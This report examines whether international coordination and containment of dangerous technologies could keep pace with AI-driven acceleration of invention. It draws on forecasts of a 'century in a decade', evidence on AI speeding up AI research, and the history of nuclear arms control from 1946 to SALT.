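# Governing rapid technological change: international coordination and containment compared with the twentieth century

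## The comparison with the twentieth century and the terms it needs

The governance of rapid technological change concerns whether states could still agree on limits to dangerous inventions in time if inventions came ten times faster than they did in the twentieth century. In that century, governments negotiated treaties on nuclear weapons, poison gas, germ warfare and battleships, and they tried to stop some of these weapons from reaching new owners. The work was slow. It succeeded for some weapons and failed for others, and a good deal of it came after armies had already used the weapon. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the reason for asking whether this work could go faster. If AI systems could do what human researchers do, science would no longer depend on a slowly growing supply of scientists, and a hundred years of invention might fit into ten.

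*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) described a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design their own successors and capability rises so quickly that people lack the time for extensive deliberation about what is happening. By 2009, several writers had already called for regulation to slow AI development.

### A century in ten years

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse have since put dates on the idea. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they imagine the discoveries, machines and political movements of 1925 to 2025 all arriving in the decade after 1925. Each event's new date is 1925 plus a tenth of the time between 1925 and the real event. The moon landing of July 1969 came about 44.5 years after the start of 1925, so it moves to the middle of 1929.

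On this timeline, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first test of an atomic bomb follows around 200 days later, in early 1927. The real interval, from December 1938 to July 1945, was about 2,400 days, so 240 would be closer. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the project starts. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Governments then set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the group that became the European Union in less than eight months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

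The century that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine compressed into a decade runs from 1925 to 2025, while the record of treaties and controls that can test their worry runs from 1900 to 2000. That record therefore includes the gas attacks of the First World War and leaves out social media. *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, the summary of an interview about the paper, calls the compressed period "the 20th century". The mismatch matters little because the two spans share 75 years, and both include the atomic bomb and the first half-century of efforts to control it. The compressed dates also serve only to illustrate pace and are not evidence of what states would have done.

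In the illustration, however, diplomats work as quickly as physicists. Governments that could found the United Nations and NATO within eight months of each other would not obviously have a problem with fast technology.

### Why the speed-up has to be uneven

MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this, and their argument depends on it. If every process ran ten times faster, including laboratory work, factory production, elections and officials' reading of memos, history would follow the same course, only sooner. In a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill went further and doubted that a uniform speed-up would make a meaningful difference. Presumably nobody living through it could tell, since their clocks and thoughts would have sped up too.

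Problems start when technology speeds up but human thought, elections, ratification and institutions speed up less or not at all. This report calls that uneven acceleration. Only the relative speeds matter, so we can picture the same problem by keeping technology at its old pace and slowing people down. MacAskill and Moorhouse do this by imagining the years 1925 to 2025 with all the same inventions, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a waking day of sixteen hours and forty minutes. A foreign minister in this world would face the same atomic bomb, missiles and rivals as the real ones did, but would have a hundred minutes a day to understand them, consult colleagues and decide.

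Let *a* be how many times faster technology advances than it did in the twentieth century, and let *b* be how many times faster negotiators and institutions work. A negotiation that used to take *T* years now takes *T*/*b* years, during which technology advances as much as it once did in *T* × *a*/*b* years. The amount of change during a negotiation therefore depends on *b* as well as *a*. If *a* = 10 and *b* = 1, a three-year negotiation spans what was once thirty years of technological change. With *a* still at 10, raising *b* to 5 reduces this to six years of change, and raising it to 10 reduces it to three, as in the twentieth century.

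One reason to expect *b* to be small is that rules set minimum times for some procedures. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the United States Food and Drug Administration, which must announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days ahead. Even during the pandemic in 2020, a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. At an acceleration factor of ten, as much would change in 15 days as in 150 days at the old pace. A legislature can shorten a notice period, but the time people need to think is harder to shorten. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether Congress might sit round the clock, with its members working in shifts. MacAskill could imagine this but doubted that it would be nearly enough. He also expects governments to take up AI advice more slowly than companies, because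 of procurement rules and worries about data privacy.

Different technologies would also accelerate at different rates. Mathematics, computer science and parts of biology could move very fast because researchers can advance them by reasoning and simulation. Other fields depend on physical experiments, which can be slow. MacAskill gives the example of nutrition, where an ideal trial of how diet early in life affects life expectancy would take about seventy years, however clever the people or machines running it. The same should hold for weapons. One that designers can perfect in simulation might arrive far sooner than it would have at the twentieth century's pace, while one that needs test ranges and large industrial plants might not. A factor of ten is therefore best read as an average of very different rates. It could also be too low, since MacAskill thinks a decade could bring several centuries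 of progress, or even a thousand years' worth.

Regulators already face a milder form of this difficulty, known as the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that a burst of technological progress would intensify this problem tenfold. The tenfold figure is right only if rulemaking does not speed up at all. The paper argues that people would struggle to make good decisions at that speed, but it does not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than slow progress.

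### Coordination and containment

States have two broad ways of limiting a dangerous technology, and faster invention would strain them differently.

Coordination means that states or developers adjust what they do by formal or informal agreement, because each does better if the others do the same. Two rivals who cap their missiles are coordinating. Each might like to have more than the other, but both prefer a cap to a race in which both spend more and neither gains. Arms control is coordination in which rivals agree to limit how they develop, test, possess or use weapons. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote its most widely used definition in 1961, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They based it on the recognition that enemies also have common interests, such as avoiding a war that neither wants and limiting the cost and risk of the arms competition.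 A state therefore cannot do arms control alone. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls "unilateral arms control" an oxymoron, although one side may well disarm a little first in the hope that the other will follow.

Containment means restricting a technology, its materials or the knowledge behind it to a few holders through secrecy, export controls, safeguards or restraint. Suppliers practise it when they refuse to sell enrichment equipment, the machinery that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, with more work, into the core of a bomb. They can do this without the would-be buyer's agreement, and usually do. But they must agree among themselves, because one willing seller can undo the others' refusal, so containment often involves some coordination.

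Other writers use the word more broadly. Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, defines containment in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025) as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. This definition suits someone asking whether humanity can control its inventions at all. But it would also count a missile cap between rivals as containment, so we could not use the term to ask whether the cap held while the technology spread.

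Coordination and containment can each work without the other. In the early 2000s the United States and Russia were keeping to treaty limits on their long-range nuclear weapons, while investigators were uncovering a clandestine international network that procured designs, materials and technologies for nuclear weapons. Coordination between the two largest arsenals was working, but containment had partly failed. In the 1950s containment largely held without coordination. The United States and the Soviet Union multiplied their warheads without any agreed ceiling, yet by the end of the decade only Britain had joined them in testing a bomb. Controls don't fully explain this, since a bomb was also very hard and expensive to build.

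Faster technological change threatens coordination and containment in different ways. Coordination takes negotiators' time, which is scarce when technology outpaces people. Containment relies on the technology staying difficult, and rapid progress tends to make difficult things easier. A state could in principle have plenty of time to negotiate and still lose containment, or run short of time while containment holds.

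### Verification and entry into force

Rivals who agree on a limit usually want to check whether the other side is keeping it, and this checking is called verification. The United Nations report *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), written by a panel of sixteen government experts, described it as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. This judgement is as much a part of verification as satellite photographs or inspections, and it can fail even when the information is good. The panel warned that some violations may be impossible to detect, or to confirm as illicit, particularly when they involve dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Inspectors also encounter military and commercial secrets that states have legitimate reasons to protect.

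Designing such checks takes both technical and negotiating expertise. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation is concerned that future negotiators will have less of this expertise because progress has stalled in arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation. If many agreements were suddenly needed, they would all have to draw on the same small group of experts.

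The United Nations panel shows how long institutions can take to reach agreement. Its members first met on 30 January 2006, ran out of scheduled sessions in August with the text unfinished, and reached consensus by correspondence on 27 June 2007. The report covered the subject as it stood in August 2006, so it was about ten months out of date when the members agreed on it. That delay did little damage to the recommendations. If technology had been moving ten times faster, the same delay would have put the report more than eight years behind, measured at the actual pace of change.

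After agreeing on a text, states must usually also ratify it, or formally consent to be bound, before the treaty enters into force and binds its parties. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. During that gap, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but the treaty's limits do not yet bind it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules for making treaties, dates from 1969 but did not enter into force until 27 January 1980. At an acceleration factor of ten, a weapons treaty that waited as long would begin to bind after roughly a century's worth of change. That wait is near the slow end of the range. Two states can provide for a treaty to bind them from the day of the last signature,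 and states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally until it enters into force.

### The claim in four premises

The fear that technology would outrun diplomacy can now be stated as an argument:

1. Technology will speed up greatly.
2. Some of the new technologies will need international agreement.
3. Agreements go out of date as technology changes.
4. Negotiation will not speed up as much as technology does.

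If all four premises hold, states would seem to need new agreements much more often, perhaps every few months, and to reach most of them late. The premises are of different kinds, and one can accept some and reject others.

The first is a forecast, and the argument works only if it holds for the dangerous technologies in particular. A tenfold speed-up in pure mathematics would matter little for arms control unless it led to something people can build.

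The word "some" matters a lot in the second premise. Most inventions that arrived between 1925 and 2025, such as penicillin and transistor radios, didn't call for an arms treaty, but the atomic bomb and biological weapons did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists candidates for the coming decades, including engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, much larger nuclear arsenals and atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical way of building objects by placing individual molecules. Ten times as many inventions per decade would mean ten times as many treaties only if the dangerous share stayed the same and each dangerous invention needed its own treaty, but one agreement might cover several.

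"Every few months" follows from the third premise. An agreement's useful life is the time during which its rules still cover the technology its drafters meant to limit. If the rules would have lasted five years at the old pace, and if only technological change makes them obsolete, then change that is ten times faster reduces the five years to six months. The second condition is a strong assumption, because treaties also end when governments fall out with each other, and faster research does not make that happen ten times as fast. Some rules may also hardly depend on the details of a technology.

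The fourth premise compares two rates, so it could be true even if diplomacy sped up. If diplomats cut negotiating time, from the start of formal talks to signature, to a third while technology went ten times faster, they would still fall behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves give some reasons to doubt the premise. They want developers to build AI tools for deal-making before an intelligence explosion begins, and they discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that would act as a third party and verifiably enforce an agreement between two states. If governments trusted such systems, verification and enforcement might stop being the hard part of a negotiation. But people would still decide at human speed whether to trust them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that a treaty enforced this way could keep binding both sides after both had come to regret it.

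## Will technology speed up this much?

A forecast of faster technology can mean that AI will improve faster, that researchers in every field will invent faster, or that inventions will be adopted faster. Writers often confuse these, but one can happen without the others. For example, a chatbot could get much better in a year when no laboratory finds an important new drug and hardly any hospitals buy the chatbot.

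The pace of invention matters most for agreements between states, because a weapon needs limits once a few states can build it, which can be long before it is common. Only three countries had tested an atomic bomb by the end of the 1950s, and they already had good reason to want a limit. Slow spread through the economy would therefore not reduce diplomats' work much, though it would make containment easier. Progress in AI creates a need for agreements indirectly, by speeding up invention in other fields. It can also create one directly when a model is itself dangerous, for instance because it can break into computer networks.

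### From research effort to a century in a decade

The argument that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade starts from the supply of researchers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make an equivalent contribution. On the trends of early 2025, developers could run about ten times as many copies of a model of given ability on the same hardware as they could the year before, and the amount of hardware for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends multiply the number of "AI researchers" by about 25 every year.

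MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human effort, which is right if we compare percentages (2,400% a year against 4%). At these rates, human effort doubles in a little under eighteen years and AI effort in less than three months.

Growth in AI research adds little to total research effort while AI does a small share of it, but the total jumps once AI does about as much as humans. Suppose that humans do 100 units of research in a year and AI does one. A year later the total is 129 units, of which AI does 25. After another year it is 733, of which AI does 625.

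MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, and perhaps well within one. They mean that AI systems could collectively do almost all the thinking that research involves. If AI could do only nine-tenths of the tasks, progress would still depend on how fast people did the rest.

Research effort has diminishing returns. Easy discoveries come first, so later ones take more work (economists call this "fishing out"). Researchers working in parallel also duplicate each other's efforts (economists call this "stepping on toes"). MacAskill and Moorhouse model both effects and find that making a century's worth of technological progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise at least 600-fold over that decade.

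Doing a century of research in a decade would require research effort to reach roughly 500 times its starting level, if effort would otherwise have grown 4% a year. That growth multiplies effort by about 50 over a century, and doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes ten times as much effort at every stage. If researchers duplicated each other's work, the required effort would be higher still.

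To allow for physical experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario still clears it easily. In that scenario, developers can no longer scale up training runs when AI reaches parity with humans, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort nevertheless grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (A later passage in the paper gives ten billion-fold for the low end, which does not match its own table.)

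The margin is so large that the exact growth rates barely matter. If the argument fails, it will probably be because AI never reaches parity or because more AI effort does not produce more invention in the way the model assumes.

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, gives one reason to doubt that technology will speed up this much. He finds that running many AI agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. If so, 25 times as many AI researchers could amount to much less than 25 times the research effort. Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like. MacAskill and Moorhouse can also reply that developers don't have to use all their gains to run more copies, and can run fewer, smarter models instead.

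### Where experiments hold research back

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for thinking and design and six for trials. If AI did the thinking and design instantly, the drug would still take six years, which is only about 1.7 times as fast. Mathematicians and programmers face almost no such wait. Particle physics would also be hard to speed up, because its experiments need very expensive machines.

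MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments would slow progress but doubt that they would prevent a century of progress in a decade. Because the overall pace is an average, the fastest fields could make up for a lack of any progress in medicine. AI researchers could also reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put enormous effort into choosing the most useful ones. In the drug example, trials would last as long as before, but fewer might fail.

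This defence depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. A common economic formula gives the two equal weight, making the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of each. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) applies it to AI research, where experiments use computing power. If experiments are held fixed, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much thinking, and a tenfold increase takes a hundred times as much, even if ideas don't get harder to find. If AI research effort grew ten-million-fold, these requirements would be a small obstacle.

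But the formula assumes that extra thinking can always compensate for missing experiments. If each advance needs a certain number of experiments, progress cannot go faster than laboratories can run them. Each description probably fits some fields. An attacker can test a cyber weapon on copies of the target's software, whereas a state that wants a nuclear weapon still has to produce the uranium or plutonium.

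### What AI companies can show so far

If AI speeds up research anywhere, it should do so first in AI research, because that work is mostly software and the developers use their own products. Company figures show heavy use of AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that, by Anthropic's count, its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. However, these figures measure code and spending, which can both grow a lot without leading to more discoveries.

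The results of a direct test were less impressive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based the test on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In that contest, 82 successive improvements had produced a 33-fold speed-up. METR had six AI models try to beat the March 2026 record, with budgets of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, they made only small contributions.

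The best evidence for acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

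Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much (post reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

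Anthropic's assessment changed during the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-driven research doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private version and thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

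On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. Anthropic has therefore forecast a doubling that it has not yet reported observing in its current models.

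Even a confirmed doubling would apply to progress in AI capabilities, not to invention in general. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that doubling overall progress, and keeping it doubled as ideas get harder to find, requires researchers to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report being about twelve times as productive. If these numbers are roughly right, speeding up researchers about tenfold has only doubled progress, even in a field with unusually quick feedback. Laboratories in other fields are unlikely to gain more from the same speed-up.

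### Whether the acceleration would feed itself

The factor could still grow if better AI kept producing better AI at an increasing rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen without any additional people or chips. They multiply three responses:

(improvement in algorithms from more research effort) × (research effort from more capable AI) × (AI capability from better algorithms)

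Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product exceeds one, the growth rate rises as AI improves. If it is below one, progress slows unless companies add more researchers or computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues set the response of algorithms to research effort at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5 on their scale, which is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of these two responses and the response of research productivity to capability is at least 1. One more point on the index must therefore make AI research at least 15% (1/6.5) more productive. Their rough estimate is 9%, which gives a product of about 0.6. They conclude that progress does not yet reach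 this threshold, but that the feedback is getting stronger. The paper came out in September, before METR's assessment.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, puts the shortfall much higher, estimating that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger. He also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. METR's findings are evidence against this, at least for Anthropic, though they rely on unreleased models and on the company's own version of the index. His argument about the strength of the loop does not depend on whether progress has recently sped up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that, in general, rapid progress can occur without amplifying itself, and amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

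A weak feedback loop would not refute the argument that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade, because the conservative scenario does not rely on one. Nor would a strong loop prove it, because Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful elsewhere. AI could become superb at optimising its own training but still be of little help to chemists and engineers.

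### Slow adoption and long timelines

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. The evidence so far fits this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

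Slow adoption would hold back invention wherever ordinary laboratories and factories have to change how they work. It is less likely to delay weapons, because a government that wants a weapon can equip a single well-funded laboratory without waiting for the rest of the economy.

Forecasts of when AI could take over research differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave long timelines for human-level AI, but did so before METR's assessment. The blogger thezvi was among those who revised their views afterwards, and *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance that an AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. A long wait would give states more time to prepare but would not make the eventual acceleration smaller.

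### Factors of two, five and ten

The table shows what different acceleration factors would mean if they lasted a decade. The research effort column repeats the rough calculation above, with 4% growth as the old pace. Its figures are too low because the calculation doesn't allow for duplication or scarce experiments. The last column assumes negotiators work no faster than before.

| Acceleration factor | Progress in a decade, at the old pace | Rise in research effort by the end | From the discovery of fission to the first bomb test | Change during a three-year negotiation, at the old pace |
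|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 years | about 4-fold | 3.3 years | 6 years |
| 5 | 50 years | about 35-fold | 16 months | 15 years |
| 10 | 100 years | about 500-fold | 8 months | 30 years |

A twofold speedup would strain diplomacy without making it hopeless, since negotiators who worked twice as fast would keep up. It only requires AI to multiply what researchers get done, not to replace them. With a fivefold speedup, governments would have little more than a year between a discovery like fission and a working weapon. A tenfold speedup probably requires AI to do nearly all the thinking in research, and experiments to become less of a bottleneck, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

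The evidence so far supports a speedup of roughly two times in AI research at one company. Nobody has measured a comparable speedup across all fields. A tenfold speedup is easier to believe for cyber weapons than for nuclear ones.

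## Nuclear arms control from 1945 to 2000

Historians know more about nuclear weapons than about any other case of rivals trying to limit a new technology. The first attempt to limit them came within months of Hiroshima. In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. A group of consultants under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the laboratory that designed the bomb, drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call it the most detailed plan for international control produced in the United States.

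### The plans of 1946

Oppenheimer's group of consultants did not think inspection could work by itself. If countries kept their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to notice every time someone diverted material to a bomb. The group proposed that a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material, and should do all the research with military uses. Cheating would then be easier to recognise, because a country that ran its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever it meant to do with the ore. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel from the Authority. Experts at the time wrongly believed that nobody could use this fuel in a weapon, so the plan had a technical flaw.

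The consultants also planned for the scheme's collapse: the Authority would spread its plants over many countries so that no great power would then have a large head start. The United States would hand over its information, factories and finally bombs in stages, but the report set no date by which the United States had to stop making new bombs.

President Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he changed it. Under his version, private companies would keep mining and refining. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. As a first step, the Soviet Union would have to open its uranium and thorium resources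 to a survey.

Five days after Baruch spoke in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that reversed Baruch's order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Verification would be weak, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

Under either plan, one side had to give up its protection before it knew whether the other would follow. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. If the United States had withdrawn after the survey, it would still have had its bombs and would also have known the locations of possible Soviet targets.

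Baruch put most of his effort into the veto. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought this was a mistake, because the only serious penalty for a great power that broke the agreement would be war, and a veto at the United Nations could not stop other countries from going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant, but it mattered to Moscow as a sign of who would be in charge. America's allies had a majority at the United Nations, and a Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation expected any controlling body to be American in practice.

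At the end of December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council would have had to act on the plan, and the Soviet Union could block it there, so the abstentions were enough to defeat it.

### Whether international control could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure would have happened even without some of its causes. Better drafting and a better negotiator would probably not have changed the outcome.

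Their most general reason is a trade-off between transparency and security, which they take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspections must reveal enough to reassure each side that the other isn't secretly building bombs, but they also reveal where the factories are, which could help a rival attack those sites. This trade-off was severe in 1946. The United States knew so little about the Soviet programme that only very intrusive inspection would have reassured it, while Stalin objected to foreign inspectors in general and had a half-built programme that a preventive strike could have wrecked.

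Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted a deal very much. Many American officials thought that the bomb made up for their shrinking army in Europe, and they expected to keep the monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to build a bomb. After August 1945 Stalin committed himself to building one, and he seems not to have feared an arms race. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 each side was negotiating mainly so that the public would blame the other if the talks failed.

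The evidence about Stalin is thinner than the evidence about Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe say they had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side. One of their witnesses is Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. They also warn against concluding too much from the outcome of a single case. The changes they think might have made control possible are all large, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal forces on both sides.

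A shortage of time was not the main reason diplomats failed to reach an agreement. In 1944 two of Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and more than two and a half years after the vote on Baruch's plan, so there was still time to negotiate after the vote.

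Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, otherwise sympathetic to pacifism, called for at least threatening war. Truman's government did neither, partly because the public was tired of war and partly because officials were so confident of their lead. The government might have been more tempted if it had known how close the Soviet Union was to having a bomb.

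### From fallout to the test ban

The two powers signed no agreement limiting their own nuclear weapons programmes for another seventeen years. (The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, but neither power was planning any there.) In the meantime, both built up their arsenals. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

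Fallout from nuclear tests revived arms control negotiations. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Over the next few years scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and in children's teeth. Voters who had no opinion about missile numbers could have strong opinions about this contamination.

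The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened formal talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and all three stopped testing soon afterwards. The talks then stalled over inspection for more than four years. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air, under water and, mostly, in space, but a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. Scientists from both blocs had agreed in the summer of 1958 on a worldwide network of monitoring stations, but within months new American data suggested that the network would leave many more events unexplained than they had thought. Inspectors would have to visit the sites to find out whether those events were explosions.

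The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections a year each side should accept under a test ban. The Americans lowered their demand from twenty to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three in December 1962, believing that Kennedy would accept, and felt cheated when he did not. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, while Kennedy doubted that the Senate would ratify a treaty with only three inspections. The Soviet Union had already ended the test moratorium by resuming testing in September 1961, and a month later it set off the largest bomb in history.

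The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom resolved their dispute over inspections by agreeing to a ban that left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. Their negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and ten days later initialled a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

The treaty took ten days to negotiate, but the idea was older. President Eisenhower had suggested a ban on atmospheric tests alone in 1959, and the United States and Britain had proposed a draft of the limited treaty in August 1962. The Soviet Union rejected both. The politics changed before July 1963. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation had run its course, and that both powers then used the treaty to settle a separate issue, the future of Germany.

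Moscow greatly feared a West Germany with nuclear weapons, and a ban on atmospheric tests would make it much harder for West Germany to develop them. In return, the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The United States would keep a large force in Germany, which protected the West Germans and gave them a reason to comply. The treaty included none of these commitments on Berlin or American troops. Cameron takes this interpretation from the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who describes the test ban as standing for "a whole web of understandings".

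The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly benefited public health but did little to slow the arms race. The signatories moved their tests underground, and most of the nuclear tests in history took place after 1963. France and China did not sign, and both tested in the atmosphere after that year, China as late as 1980.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries the next problem. Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, thought that as many as seven countries besides West Germany, including China, might acquire them in the near term. American officials worried that a small war between new nuclear states could draw in both superpowers, and that a country with its own bomb could more easily ignore Washington. The Soviet government also worried about being drawn into such a war, and about nuclear-armed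 countries ignoring Moscow.

The remaining obstacle was again Germany. The United States had been planning a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, to give the West Germans a part in nuclear operations, and this looked to the Soviets like disguised proliferation. In the second half of 1966, with India apparently moving towards a weapon, both sides gave way. The Americans quietly let the plan lapse, and the Soviets stopped pressing for wording that would have banned NATO's existing arrangements, under which allied crews trained to deliver American bombs in wartime. The drafters deliberately made the treaty's first two articles loose enough to permit these arrangements.

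The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, divides its members into two groups. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others to get them. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection of their civilian nuclear plants. In the usual account of the bargain, they get in return access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear-armed members will work towards disarmament.

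Cameron reviews research suggesting that the two benefits promised in return, civilian nuclear cooperation and disarmament, were weaker than this account implies. Members could go on cooperating on civilian projects with countries that had not signed, and the United States was slow to reward those that joined or to cut off important ones that stayed out, such as Brazil. Article VI commits the parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament but sets no deadline and lists no cuts. Most governments that signed seem to have done so mainly because each was safer if its neighbours had no bomb, and was willing to give up its own option to build one to get that. The promise of disarmament made their second-class status easier to defend at home.

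If this is right, the treaty is less fragile than a simple exchange, in which other countries forgo nuclear weapons in return for disarmament by the nuclear states. The nuclear states have not disarmed, yet almost all the others have stayed in. But a country has this reason to stay in only if its neighbours are also willing to forgo nuclear weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

### SALT I and rough parity

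In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for the first time over the weapons they aimed at each other. McNamara had pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences in 1967, but Kosygin thought that defending one's own people was the moral thing to do and was not persuaded. By the summer of 1968 Moscow had agreed to talk. The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia just as the two governments were about to announce the talks, which delayed the first session until November 1969.

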